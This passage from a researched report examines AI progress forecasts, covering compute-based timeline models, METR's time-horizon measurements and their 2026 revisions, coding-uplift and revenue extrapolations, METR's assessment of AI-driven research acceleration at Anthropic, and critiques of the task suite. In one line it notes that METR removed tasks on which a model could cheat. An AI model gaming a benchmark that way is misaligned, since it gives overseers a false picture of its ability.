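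Both the time horizon and OpenAI's total research compute grew at roughly constant rates up to 2025. In this model, both rates can be constant only if ε was constant too. If ε stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon, because slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether ε is constant on two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family differ in size but use nearly the same training methods, so comparing them shows the effect of compute alone. Across about four OOMs of compute, a single slope accounted for 91% of the variation within each combination of family and benchmark, and 95% after an adjustment for the Llama models, which were all trained on the same amount of data. They estimated ε at about 0.45, so ten times as much training compute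 with the same algorithms makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long.

The test supports the model but doesn't confirm it, because it covers only two families and gains levelled off somewhat among the largest models. The researchers also used their ε to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year. This is close to Ho and colleagues' result, but the 95% interval runs from about 2-fold to 37-fold.

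They based their estimates of future compute on OpenAI's own spending forecasts up to 2030, as reported by The Information. In these forecasts, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards.

| Milestone | Effect of the slowdown |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years later |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 2033 instead of 2029 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years later |

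Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress falls after the slowdown. In a simplified example, if the 50-minute horizon of February 2025 doubles every seven months until the start of 2028 and every 14 months after that, it doubles five times before the slowdown. One-month tasks need 2.6 more doublings, so they arrive about a year and a half later than they would have without the slowdown. One-year tasks need 6.2 more and arrive more than three and a half years later.

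The delays depend on how fast the horizon grows before the slowdown. If it doubles every four months, as it has since 2024, AI systems can complete one-month tasks at 50% success in 2027, before the slowdown begins, so there is no delay. At 80% success, halving the growth rate in 2028 delays this milestone by less than three months. The delays in the table therefore apply mainly if the slower trend since 2019 holds.

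The estimated delays could also be too short. When Whitfill and colleagues allowed the benefit of additional compute to shrink as models grow, as the levelling off suggested it might, the delay for one-week tasks rose from two years to seven. But their central assumption, that only compute limits research, could make the estimates too long. It means that adding AI researchers cannot speed up research, so the model rules out the self-sustaining improvement in software that the AI Futures Project considers possible. Including human researchers makes little difference. With OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute would slow the time horizon's growth by 45% instead of 50%. Nobody has measured how far very large amounts of AI labour could replace experiments.

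These models can also estimate the effects of policy. A government limit on training compute would slow progress in either model, but by much less in the AI Futures Model if AI already does much of the research. In 2026 the AI Futures Project added to its model the time needed to train a new AI system before better algorithms take effect, partly to study such limits.

### Compute as a bound on the date

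Karnofsky had defended Cotra's report on different grounds. He thought transformative AI was more likely to come from narrow products that improve and spread until together they can automate much of science. He did not expect anyone to build it as her calculation assumed, in one giant training run that learns the hardest tasks by trial and error. He also agreed that her model left out obvious obstacles, such as collecting suitable training data.

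Karnofsky thought Cotra's calculation still limited which forecasts were reasonable. According to her projections, developers would be "swimming in compute" by 2060, able to afford almost any training run she thought might be necessary. They would also have had 40 years to solve the other problems. He therefore gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. For 2060, he could understand estimates as low as 25% or as high as 75%, but found it hard to see how anyone could justify a figure outside that range. For 2036, he had little sympathy for anything below 10% or above 50%.

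The lower bound on the probability by 2036 has held up well, but the upper bound has not. Astral Codex Ten says current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and anyone whose median is 2030 puts the probability by 2036 above 50%. Bounds derived from compute depend on the growth rate just as a central estimate does, and Karnofsky's bounds inherited the same error about algorithms.

The corrected rate changes the bounds considerably. The table below starts from Grok 4 in mid-2025, at 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020 terms, and gives the approximate year developers would reach each of Cotra's median requirements.

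| Hypothesis | FLOP with 2020 methods | Year at 10.7-fold growth | Year at 3.6-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10³¹ | 2027 | 2029 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2031 | 2035 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2034 | 2042 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2037 | 2047 |

At the faster rate, hypotheses that differ by a factor of ten billion are only ten years apart, so disputes over the brain came to matter less than disputes over growth. The slower column could represent a world in which algorithms keep improving threefold a year while physical compute grows only 1.2-fold.

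The later dates in the faster column are probably too early. Meeting the medium-horizon requirement by 2031 would take a training run of about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, some 800 times as large as Grok 4's, and Crox expected electricity supply to become a constraint at around 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra also set limits on how far better algorithms could reduce the compute required. Under her short-horizon hypothesis, the limit was about 100-fold, but threefold progress a year had already produced a reduction of more than 200-fold by 2025. Her other limits, from 1,000-fold to 100,000-fold, would start to take effect within a few years if they are right.

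The bound is still useful for interpreting why AI falls short. If developers exceed the medium-horizon compute requirement and AI still cannot do a researcher's job, a shortage of compute becomes a less convincing explanation. Forecasters would have more reason to suspect that the obstacle is training data, long feedback times or the failure of current methods to produce some necessary ability.

### What effective compute measures

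The size of any gain in effective compute depends on the test used to judge whether two models are equally capable. Suppose a new method matches an old model's text prediction with a quarter of the compute and its mathematics scores with a fortieth. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP using the new method then counts as 4 × 10²⁶ if the test is text prediction and 4 × 10²⁷ if it is mathematics.

Forecasters can measure physical compute without agreeing on a scale for AI's abilities, but they need such a scale to measure algorithmic progress. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from less than twofold to 60-fold a year, partly because researchers used different tests. A forecaster who takes the growth rate from one kind of test and the compute requirement from another can be wrong by several orders of magnitude, even if the arithmetic is correct.

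The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 shows how far the measures can diverge. The AI Futures Project models it as a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. If GPT-5's training run was about three times as large as GPT-4's, software has to account for a factor of more than 3,000 in under two and a half years. The threefold annual rate in Crox's comparison gives a factor of about 14 for software over the same period. Much of the difference comes from reasoning training, which raises scores on difficult tasks far more than it improves text prediction. In 2026 the forecasters replaced effective compute with the Epoch Capabilities Index as the default display on their forecasting model's website, partly because they increasingly doubted that a single amount of training compute could determine what an AI model can do.

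Reasoning models also perform better when given more time to think, which raises the cost of running them but not of training them. The same trained model can therefore have different levels of ability at different prices. The AI Futures Project accounts for this by requiring an Automated Coder to be efficient enough for a company to use in place of its engineers. If a company could match an Automated Coder's work in 2031 only at enormous expense, and in 2035 at a practical cost, the project's forecast date would be 2035. A forecast of the first successful demonstration would give 2031. The gap between the two dates depends on how fast the cost of running AI falls.

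## 2026: the task suite runs out and forecasters add new measures

METR can measure a time horizon only while the best models still fail a substantial share of its longest tasks. By early 2026 it had few tasks left that those models often failed, and by August the AI Futures Project had added two other measures to its forecast.

### A larger suite and a faster trend

In January, METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228. METR added 73 tasks from HCAST that had since passed its quality checks. It removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, a model could cheat, or the scoring had errors. The suite now had 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR had timed people on only five of these 31 and estimated the length of the rest.

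The extra tasks made the results for strong models less uncertain. The upper bound on the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, for example, fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The growth rate changed too:

| Models included | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, reusing old scores for the earliest models |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days (4.3 months) |
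| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Most of the change in the post-2023 doubling time came from new estimates for models METR had already tested. The estimated horizon fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and rose from 289 minutes to 320 for Opus 4.5, so the gap between them grew from 5.7 doublings to 6.5. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The choice of tasks can evidently change the doubling time by about a fifth, which is a reason to give little weight to small differences between published rates.

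### Possible reasons for the faster pace

Both suites show faster growth since 2024, so the new tasks cannot fully explain the speedup. *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year*, a forum post from early 2026, puts the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and discusses several possible causes. One is the rapid growth of reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind reasoning models, which probably could not continue for much more than another year. Another is that developers let models think for longer, which becomes expensive. If either was the main cause, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027.

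Even a temporary speedup would have a lasting effect. If the horizon doubled every 3.5 months instead of every seven for two years, it would double 3.4 more times and end up about ten times longer than at the old pace. Reaching that length at the old pace would take two more years.

The speed-up may also be specific to the kind of work METR tests. Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test that developers had not targeted in the same way. But the WeirdML V2 results cover only about a year before the first reasoning models, which is too short a period to rule out acceleration.

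Readers of the forum post noticed that the 80% horizon had followed a different path. It rose quickly until o3 and then seemed to return to its earlier slope, and Claude Opus 4.6 was close to the line through o3 and GPT-5.2. Some suspected that noise had inflated the latest 50% horizons.

The scale may also be uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the 228 tasks using results from 26 AI systems. METR's method assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian instead estimated the relationship from the data and found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

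The best models passed through most of the easy range between GPT-4 in 2023 and o1 in December 2024, so some of the growth in that period required less improvement in the models than it seemed to. If Fithian is right, the same growth rate since then reflects faster improvement.

### Claude Opus 4.6 and the 16-hour limit

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR estimated its 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or nearly 16 months of progress at one doubling every 4.3 months. The result therefore could not show whether the model was ahead of the trend or behind it.

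The interval was so wide because the model failed too few tasks. The suite contained 19 software-engineering tasks that METR estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. With so few hard tasks, METR could not precisely estimate the task length at which the model's success rate falls to 50%. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded suite as nearly saturated.

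The results also became more sensitive to the analysis method. When METR removed the term that had been flattening its curves, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed less.

On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Opus 4.6's central estimate was already less than half a doubling below that limit, a gap that growth at the recent pace would close in less than two months. Extending the scale would take a lot of work by human experts, because three successful attempts at a single 40-hour task require at least 120 hours.

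### Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra had published her predictions for the year on 14 January. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

By 5 March she considered the forecast much too conservative. In Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she did not take Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate literally, because there were few long tasks and many of the figures for how long they take humans were guesses. She gave more weight to how many of the longest tasks it could solve. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a large game to a new platform, work that would take one person weeks or months. These projects had unusually precise specifications,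 but the results were still better than most people expected.

She no longer thought it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of such progress. She now guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year on the kinds of software tasks METR uses, if anyone could measure it. Going from 12 hours to 100 takes about three doublings, so the horizon would need to double about every three and a half months.

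Cotra also doubted that the measure would still mean much at that length. A one-hour task such as fixing a failing test is almost impossible to divide, because each step depends on what the programmer has just learned. A simple browser game that takes a day to build has separate parts, but changing one keeps affecting the others. A month-long project is easier to divide, and a team may finish it sooner by working on several parts at once. People nearly always break projects that take years of work into pieces. She compared a large software project to a school test of a hundred questions, which is really a hundred 30-second tasks.

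If all long projects were like this, an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size. Some AI agents would divide up the work and others would do the pieces, using written records so that no single agent had to remember the whole project. Cotra thought this probably would not work completely. People on a project benefit from understanding its larger purpose, and dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers who lack that understanding might take two months. But AI agents are cheap to run and don't tire of tedious work, so they could do far more planning and record-keeping than a human team would tolerate.

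Her argument creates a problem for any forecast that requires a horizon of months or years. METR counts a project as one long task only if the work is hard to divide, so fewer projects qualify as the required length increases. A mathematician's year on one hard conjecture may qualify, but most year-long software projects may not. One of Cotra's colleagues proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would give a lower value to work that divides easily.

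### The April update

The AI Futures Project kept the time horizon as its main evidence in its April update but changed two assumptions. Because of Time Horizon 1.1 and the results for new models, Kokotajlo shortened the assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland shortened it to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder (AC) would need from three working years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

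A simple exponential curve shows roughly how much each change matters. From an 80% horizon of one hour, reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, or 69 months at the old rate, while reaching one working year takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at Kokotajlo's new rate. The faster doubling accounts for about 19 of the 25 months saved, and the lower requirement for the other six. The full model includes other effects. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about a year and a half earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved to mid-2030.

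The forecasters also considered evidence from outside the tests. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had passed $2.5 billion in annualized revenue within nine months of its release. Some researchers at AI companies still expected automated AI research sooner than the forecasters did, but the forecasters gave this only a little weight because many other researchers disagreed.

### Coding uplift and revenue

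In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the time-horizon method had "huge weaknesses", including uncertainty about what horizon an AC would need and disagreement over whether time horizons grow superexponentially. The update added two other ways to estimate when an AC would arrive.

The forecasters preferred coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. If that quantity grows exponentially, then:

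months = T × log₂((required uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

T is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings:

months = 5 × log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 21

Counting from August 2026 gives May 2028. The table changes one input at a time.

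| Inputs | Months to AC | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The required value matters much less here than it did for the time horizon. The AI Futures Model gives a median of 32, and using that instead of 20 delays the date by less than four months. In the 2025 forecast, by contrast, Lifland's plausible range for the required time horizon ran from one month to 1,200 years.

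The present uplift is harder to establish. A METR trial that timed developers with and without AI gave figures between 1.04 and 1.2. These were probably too low, because some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. Others worked on several tasks at once with AI agents, so their time per task was no longer a reliable measure. At the high end, Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 gave answers with a geometric mean of 4.

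METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier staff survey, citing its sample size and the wording and coarseness of its questions. People also struggle to judge how much AI speeds them up. Lifland and colleagues accepted that employees probably overestimate this uplift, but argued that a constant bias would not affect the growth rate. For example, if every answer gave twice the true value of the uplift minus 1, the doubling time would stay the same.

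In the surveys, uplift had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus 1 had therefore grown twelvefold, doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Claude Mythos Preview was unusually far above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo then chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) suggests a way to measure uplift without relying on opinions. It gave every participant the same task, making a model-training script run faster, and randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because the study compares two AI models, it measures how uplift is growing rather than its total size,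 and one task cannot establish the rate for all research.

The other new method extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which shows what customers will pay for AI's work. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. Combined revenue can grow faster each year even if no company's growth speeds up, because OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, which makes Anthropic a larger share of the total. For example, if both companies start with equal revenue and keep growing at 3.5-fold and tenfold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and about 8.3-fold in the next. It was still unknown whether Anthropic could keep growing tenfold as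 the larger company.

Lifland and colleagues found that all three methods gave similar dates for AC, which they took as a somewhat encouraging sign. The agreement is only modest support for those dates, since the same people chose the inputs for each method. Their overall medians in August were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as technically feasible.

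### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The forecasters revised these dates within three months, mainly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The study examined Anthropic from the inside and estimated how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of that speedup came from AI.

METR staff worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but provided free use of its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised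 if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI). Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other companies' models, the result fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look too fast, or other companies may have trained their models more specifically for the tests.

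METR is less sure what caused the speed-up than that it happened. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. They found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

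Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative had been removed. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose which ones depended on the missing material. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise little change in pace. The case for sustained acceleration relies partly on models Anthropic had not released.

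The result surprised several forecasters. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

Doubling the overall pace of progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast. Cotra (2026) explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, based on the public version of the assessment. If training compute and better algorithms each contribute one unit of progress a year, the total is two. To reach four units while compute still contributes one, algorithms have to contribute three. Cotra allowed for a range of two to three times the previous rate of algorithmic progress.

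Better algorithms require both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute stays the same, the rate of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also become harder to find as progress speeds up, so maintaining the faster pace takes still more. Cotra estimated a labour uplift of about 10, close to the 12 that Anthropic employees reported informally. She called the estimate very uncertain, and it depends heavily on how well extra labour can make up for limited compute.

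With an uplift of 10, Kokotajlo's formula leaves only 1.1 doublings before an AC. Those take a little over five months, so the date moves from May 2028 to about April 2027. Anthropic's uplift may differ considerably from the average across AI companies, but such a large change from one input explains why the assessment affected forecasts so much.

### The November forecasts

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) estimated that METR's results implied AI had raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times the historical rate. That was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, the same group had put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

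The update concentrates on the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), a more demanding milestone than AC. A company with a SAR would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of a SAR before 2029. All the forecasters now expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

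| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the labour uplift that employees report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

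The first four methods do not model AI speeding up research further, so they could give dates that are too late. But self-reported uplift may be too high, which would make dates based on it too early.

For the last method, the forecasters ran their existing model with many combinations of inputs and discarded every run that did not reproduce METR's estimate. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, the date became later, because the remaining runs had slower growth. Few of the original runs met even the first condition, so the February 2027 date depends on unusual inputs to a model whose prediction had just been badly wrong. The forecasters considered several explanations for the error but reached no firm conclusion.

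They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors, though they thought it very unlikely that any error would overturn the main conclusions. But METR's assessment was the largest reason for the change, so the five methods should not count as five independent confirmations. If METR has overestimated AI's contribution at Anthropic, much of the case for 2027 weakens.

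### A longer task suite

On 20 November, METR published results from a new suite of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence from METR's tests of public models. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite, called TH2, includes tasks estimated to take humans much longer than earlier ones, and that time horizons are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on a separate group of tasks that require judgement.

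Faisal (2026), citing reporting by The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a tenfold increase each year. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

If a working week means 40 hours, Astra had reached the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast when OpenAI released it in September, but it was well short of the 100 hours she guessed in March for the end of the year. Converting its Epoch Capabilities Index score, at one doubling of the horizon for every five points, gives a horizon of about 32 hours. The two figures are close, given METR's usual error of a factor of two.

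The lengths of the longest tasks are still uncertain. If people would need only half as long to complete them as METR estimated, the newest models' horizons would also be half as long, a difference of 3.6 months of progress. If the 40-hour estimate is right, METR's original milestone of one working month, or 167 hours, is about two doublings away, and a model would reach it around April or May 2027 at the new rate. In March 2025, METR's trend of doubling every seven months implied a date of August 2029.

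## Whether the measured trend carries over to real work

Critics of time-horizon forecasts make two claims that are easy to confuse. One is that measured horizons are too long, so an AI with a measured horizon of 40 hours can handle only much shorter tasks in an ordinary job. The other is that ability at real work doubles more slowly than the measured horizon does.

The two errors affect a forecast very differently. If the measured horizon is always G times too long, AI reaches any given length of real task later than the chart implies by:

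delay = T × log₂(G)

T is the doubling time. At METR's latest figure of 3.6 months, a tenfold error in the level shifts the forecast date by 12 months, whether the milestone is a week-long task or a year-long one. An error in the growth rate shifts the date more the further away the milestone is.

### Tidy tasks and messy ones

METR's tasks are tidier than most paid work, and its researchers listed the differences themselves. A computer scores every task, which leaves little room for work whose quality is a matter of opinion. The agent does not have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks limit its resources or penalize a single mistake, and the environment rarely changes unless the agent changes it.

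Kwa and colleagues scored the tasks in HCAST and RE-Bench, the two sets of longer tasks, on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or takes place in a changing environment. Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance on the messier half improved at about the same pace as on the tidier half, with no sign of levelling off. The comparison therefore supports the claim that measured task lengths overstate what models can do in messier real work, but not the claim that models improve more slowly there.

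In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin draws a harsher conclusion from the same data. None of the models in the paper succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. Witkin argues that this should have been the headline result, since METR had described messiness as a feature of hard real-world tasks. He has a point about the publicity, because many people who saw the chart never learned how much worse the models did on messier tasks. But a low success rate in early 2025 is weak evidence of how fast the models were improving.

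METR addresses part of this objection in its paper, arguing that even if the measurements were wrong by a factor of ten, the trend would still lead within a decade to AI that can do many software tasks that take people days or weeks. At the seven-month doubling time METR used then, a tenfold error would delay that by just under two years, so the claim holds as long as the growth rate is right.

The evidence on the growth rate is limited, because even the messier tasks come from METR's own suite and are scored automatically. Kwa and colleagues say they cannot rule out meaningfully slower trends on the tasks in a software engineer's job. One reader of Witkin's article suggested that critics should predict exactly where the trend will fail to generalise, so that later results could test those predictions. METR's 2025 study of other benchmarks largely contradicted those who had expected no such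 trend outside software.

METR also tested AI agents on problems in its own code that took contractors 5 to 18 times as long to solve as the staff who maintained it. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, and worse than the maintainers' times would predict. To forecast when AI could replace an experienced maintainer, an employer should therefore divide the measured horizon by roughly 5 to 18, which adds 8 to 15 months to the forecast at the current doubling time. This adjustment isn't needed for replacing a freelancer new to the project.

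### How long the tasks take people

Witkin considers the human completion times a worse problem than the tidiness of the tasks. The original chart relied on 286 successful attempts at HCAST tasks, or about three per task, by people METR found mainly through its employees' professional contacts. They earned $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. Only the fastest person on each task received the speed bonus, so Witkin thinks most would have earned more by working slowly.

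METR's supporters reply that such errors affect every task alike and so leave the doubling time unchanged. Witkin answers that the errors are probably uneven. A specialist might save little time on a short task and a great deal on a long one, in which case METR's times exaggerate the difference in length between the two. For example, a horizon that grows from 10 minutes to 10 hours has doubled 5.9 times. If specialists would need only two hours for the 10-hour tasks, but still 10 minutes for the short ones, the horizon has doubled only 3.6 times over the same period, and a doubling time of four months becomes 6.6 months.

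Estimates of task length can be less accurate for some tasks than for others, which distorts the trend. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems come from real open-source projects, and got a doubling time of about 70 days, half that of their own suite over the same period. They suspected that this was too fast, because the estimated completion times were too low for the easiest problems, which made the weaker models' horizons look too short.

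However, several of the known errors in METR's own times make growth look too slow. Witkin cites METR's review of 50 recordings, in which people doing 5- to 15-minute tasks spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit answers. If half of a 10-minute task is reading instructions, the work itself takes five minutes, and getting from there to a 10-hour task takes one more doubling. On long tasks, *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* points out that people could drop tasks when they were making no progress and mostly had to stop after eight hours. Their failed attempts did not count, so the hardest tasks probably look too short.

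Memorised answers could also distort the results. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks in METR's suite. The solutions were public for 11 of them, and another 10 had public tasks but no public solutions. Models may have seen this material in training, which would raise their scores. Measured growth would also be too fast if newer models had memorised more of it than older ones, but Witkin does not show that they had.

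*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tests how much the human task times matter. METR treats these times as exactly known. ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons and the trend after allowing for the small number of attempts, the failures METR had left out, and the tasks that no human completed.

| Change to the human times | Effect on time horizons | Effect on forecast dates at a 3.6-month doubling time |
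|---|---|---|
| Include uncertainty about each task's time | Error ranges 14% wider | No consistent shift |
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer | 1–2 months earlier |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter | About 4 months either way |

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would stay between roughly 3.2 and 4.0 months.

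ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and has asked METR for the data. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizon would be growing faster than the chart shows. The reanalysis also does not settle Witkin's argument about specialists, which would require timing different people on the same tasks. Until somebody does that, the human times are a good reason to think any particular horizon could be off by a factor of two or more, but a weak reason to expect slower growth.

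Some critics think METR's method understates growth. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% success rate with the success rate of the people METR timed. It estimates the task length up to which an AI is more reliable than those people, and reports that this length doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

The faster figure does not require extra AI progress. People's success rates fall more gently than an AI's as tasks get longer, so the two curves cross at some length, and a small improvement in the AI moves the crossing point a long way. If the human curve is 72% as steep as the AI's, the crossing point doubles 3.6 times as often as the AI's own horizon, which is the ratio of 6.8 to 1.9. The crossing point also depends on how often people succeeded, and METR's pay scheme encouraged them to give up early.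 The crossing point is useful for estimating when AI will outperform these particular people, but it is a poor guide to how fast AI is improving.

### Work that calls for judgement

The way companies train AI is a better reason to expect two different growth rates. Reinforcement learning suits work that a computer can check, but a new research direction may take months to prove right or wrong, so it is much harder to reward a model for choosing a good one. AI could therefore improve quickly on the kind of work METR's suite measures and more slowly on other work, and an automatically scored test would not show the difference.

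METR added some tasks that are harder to check in November 2026. In one, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers graded the designs. In another, the models had to score philosophical arguments. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none of the AI-designed tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments.

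The same account reports some improvement at designing tests. Models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar", while newer ones such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none of the designs was useful, unless METR set the bar somewhat lower than usefulness. Either way, the models were much further behind experts at designing tests than at programming tasks.

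Nobody can calculate a doubling time from two grades on a scale like this, because the step from "clearly below" to "borderline above" might be as large as the year's progress in coding or much smaller. Matt Putz, one of the METR researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The full title of Kinniment and colleagues' report says that AI's research abilities "are getting harder to measure". The judgement tasks are therefore good evidence of AI's current level of ability but don't establish how fast it is growing.

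### Work inside AI companies

AI companies can observe what happens when their own researchers give models real tasks, which no test suite reproduces. OpenAI published such data in November 2026. According to Newsroom America, its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

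In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimates the size of this gap at an 80% success rate. He converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) into METR horizons and compared them with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use the same models. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as those in the OpenAI data and 41 times as long as those in the Google data. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario were 111 and 114 times as long, respectively.

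Naam also compares OpenAI's and Google's agents with the most capable models available at the start of September, for which he calculates an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which implies that OpenAI's agents are 80% reliable on real tasks of about 12 minutes and Google's on tasks of about nine minutes. The 33-fold and 41-fold gaps are a fairer test of METR's measure because they compare each model with itself, while the larger ratios also include the difference between OpenAI's or Google's models and the best available.

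Naam answers three objections to his calculation, and the published numbers show how much each could explain.

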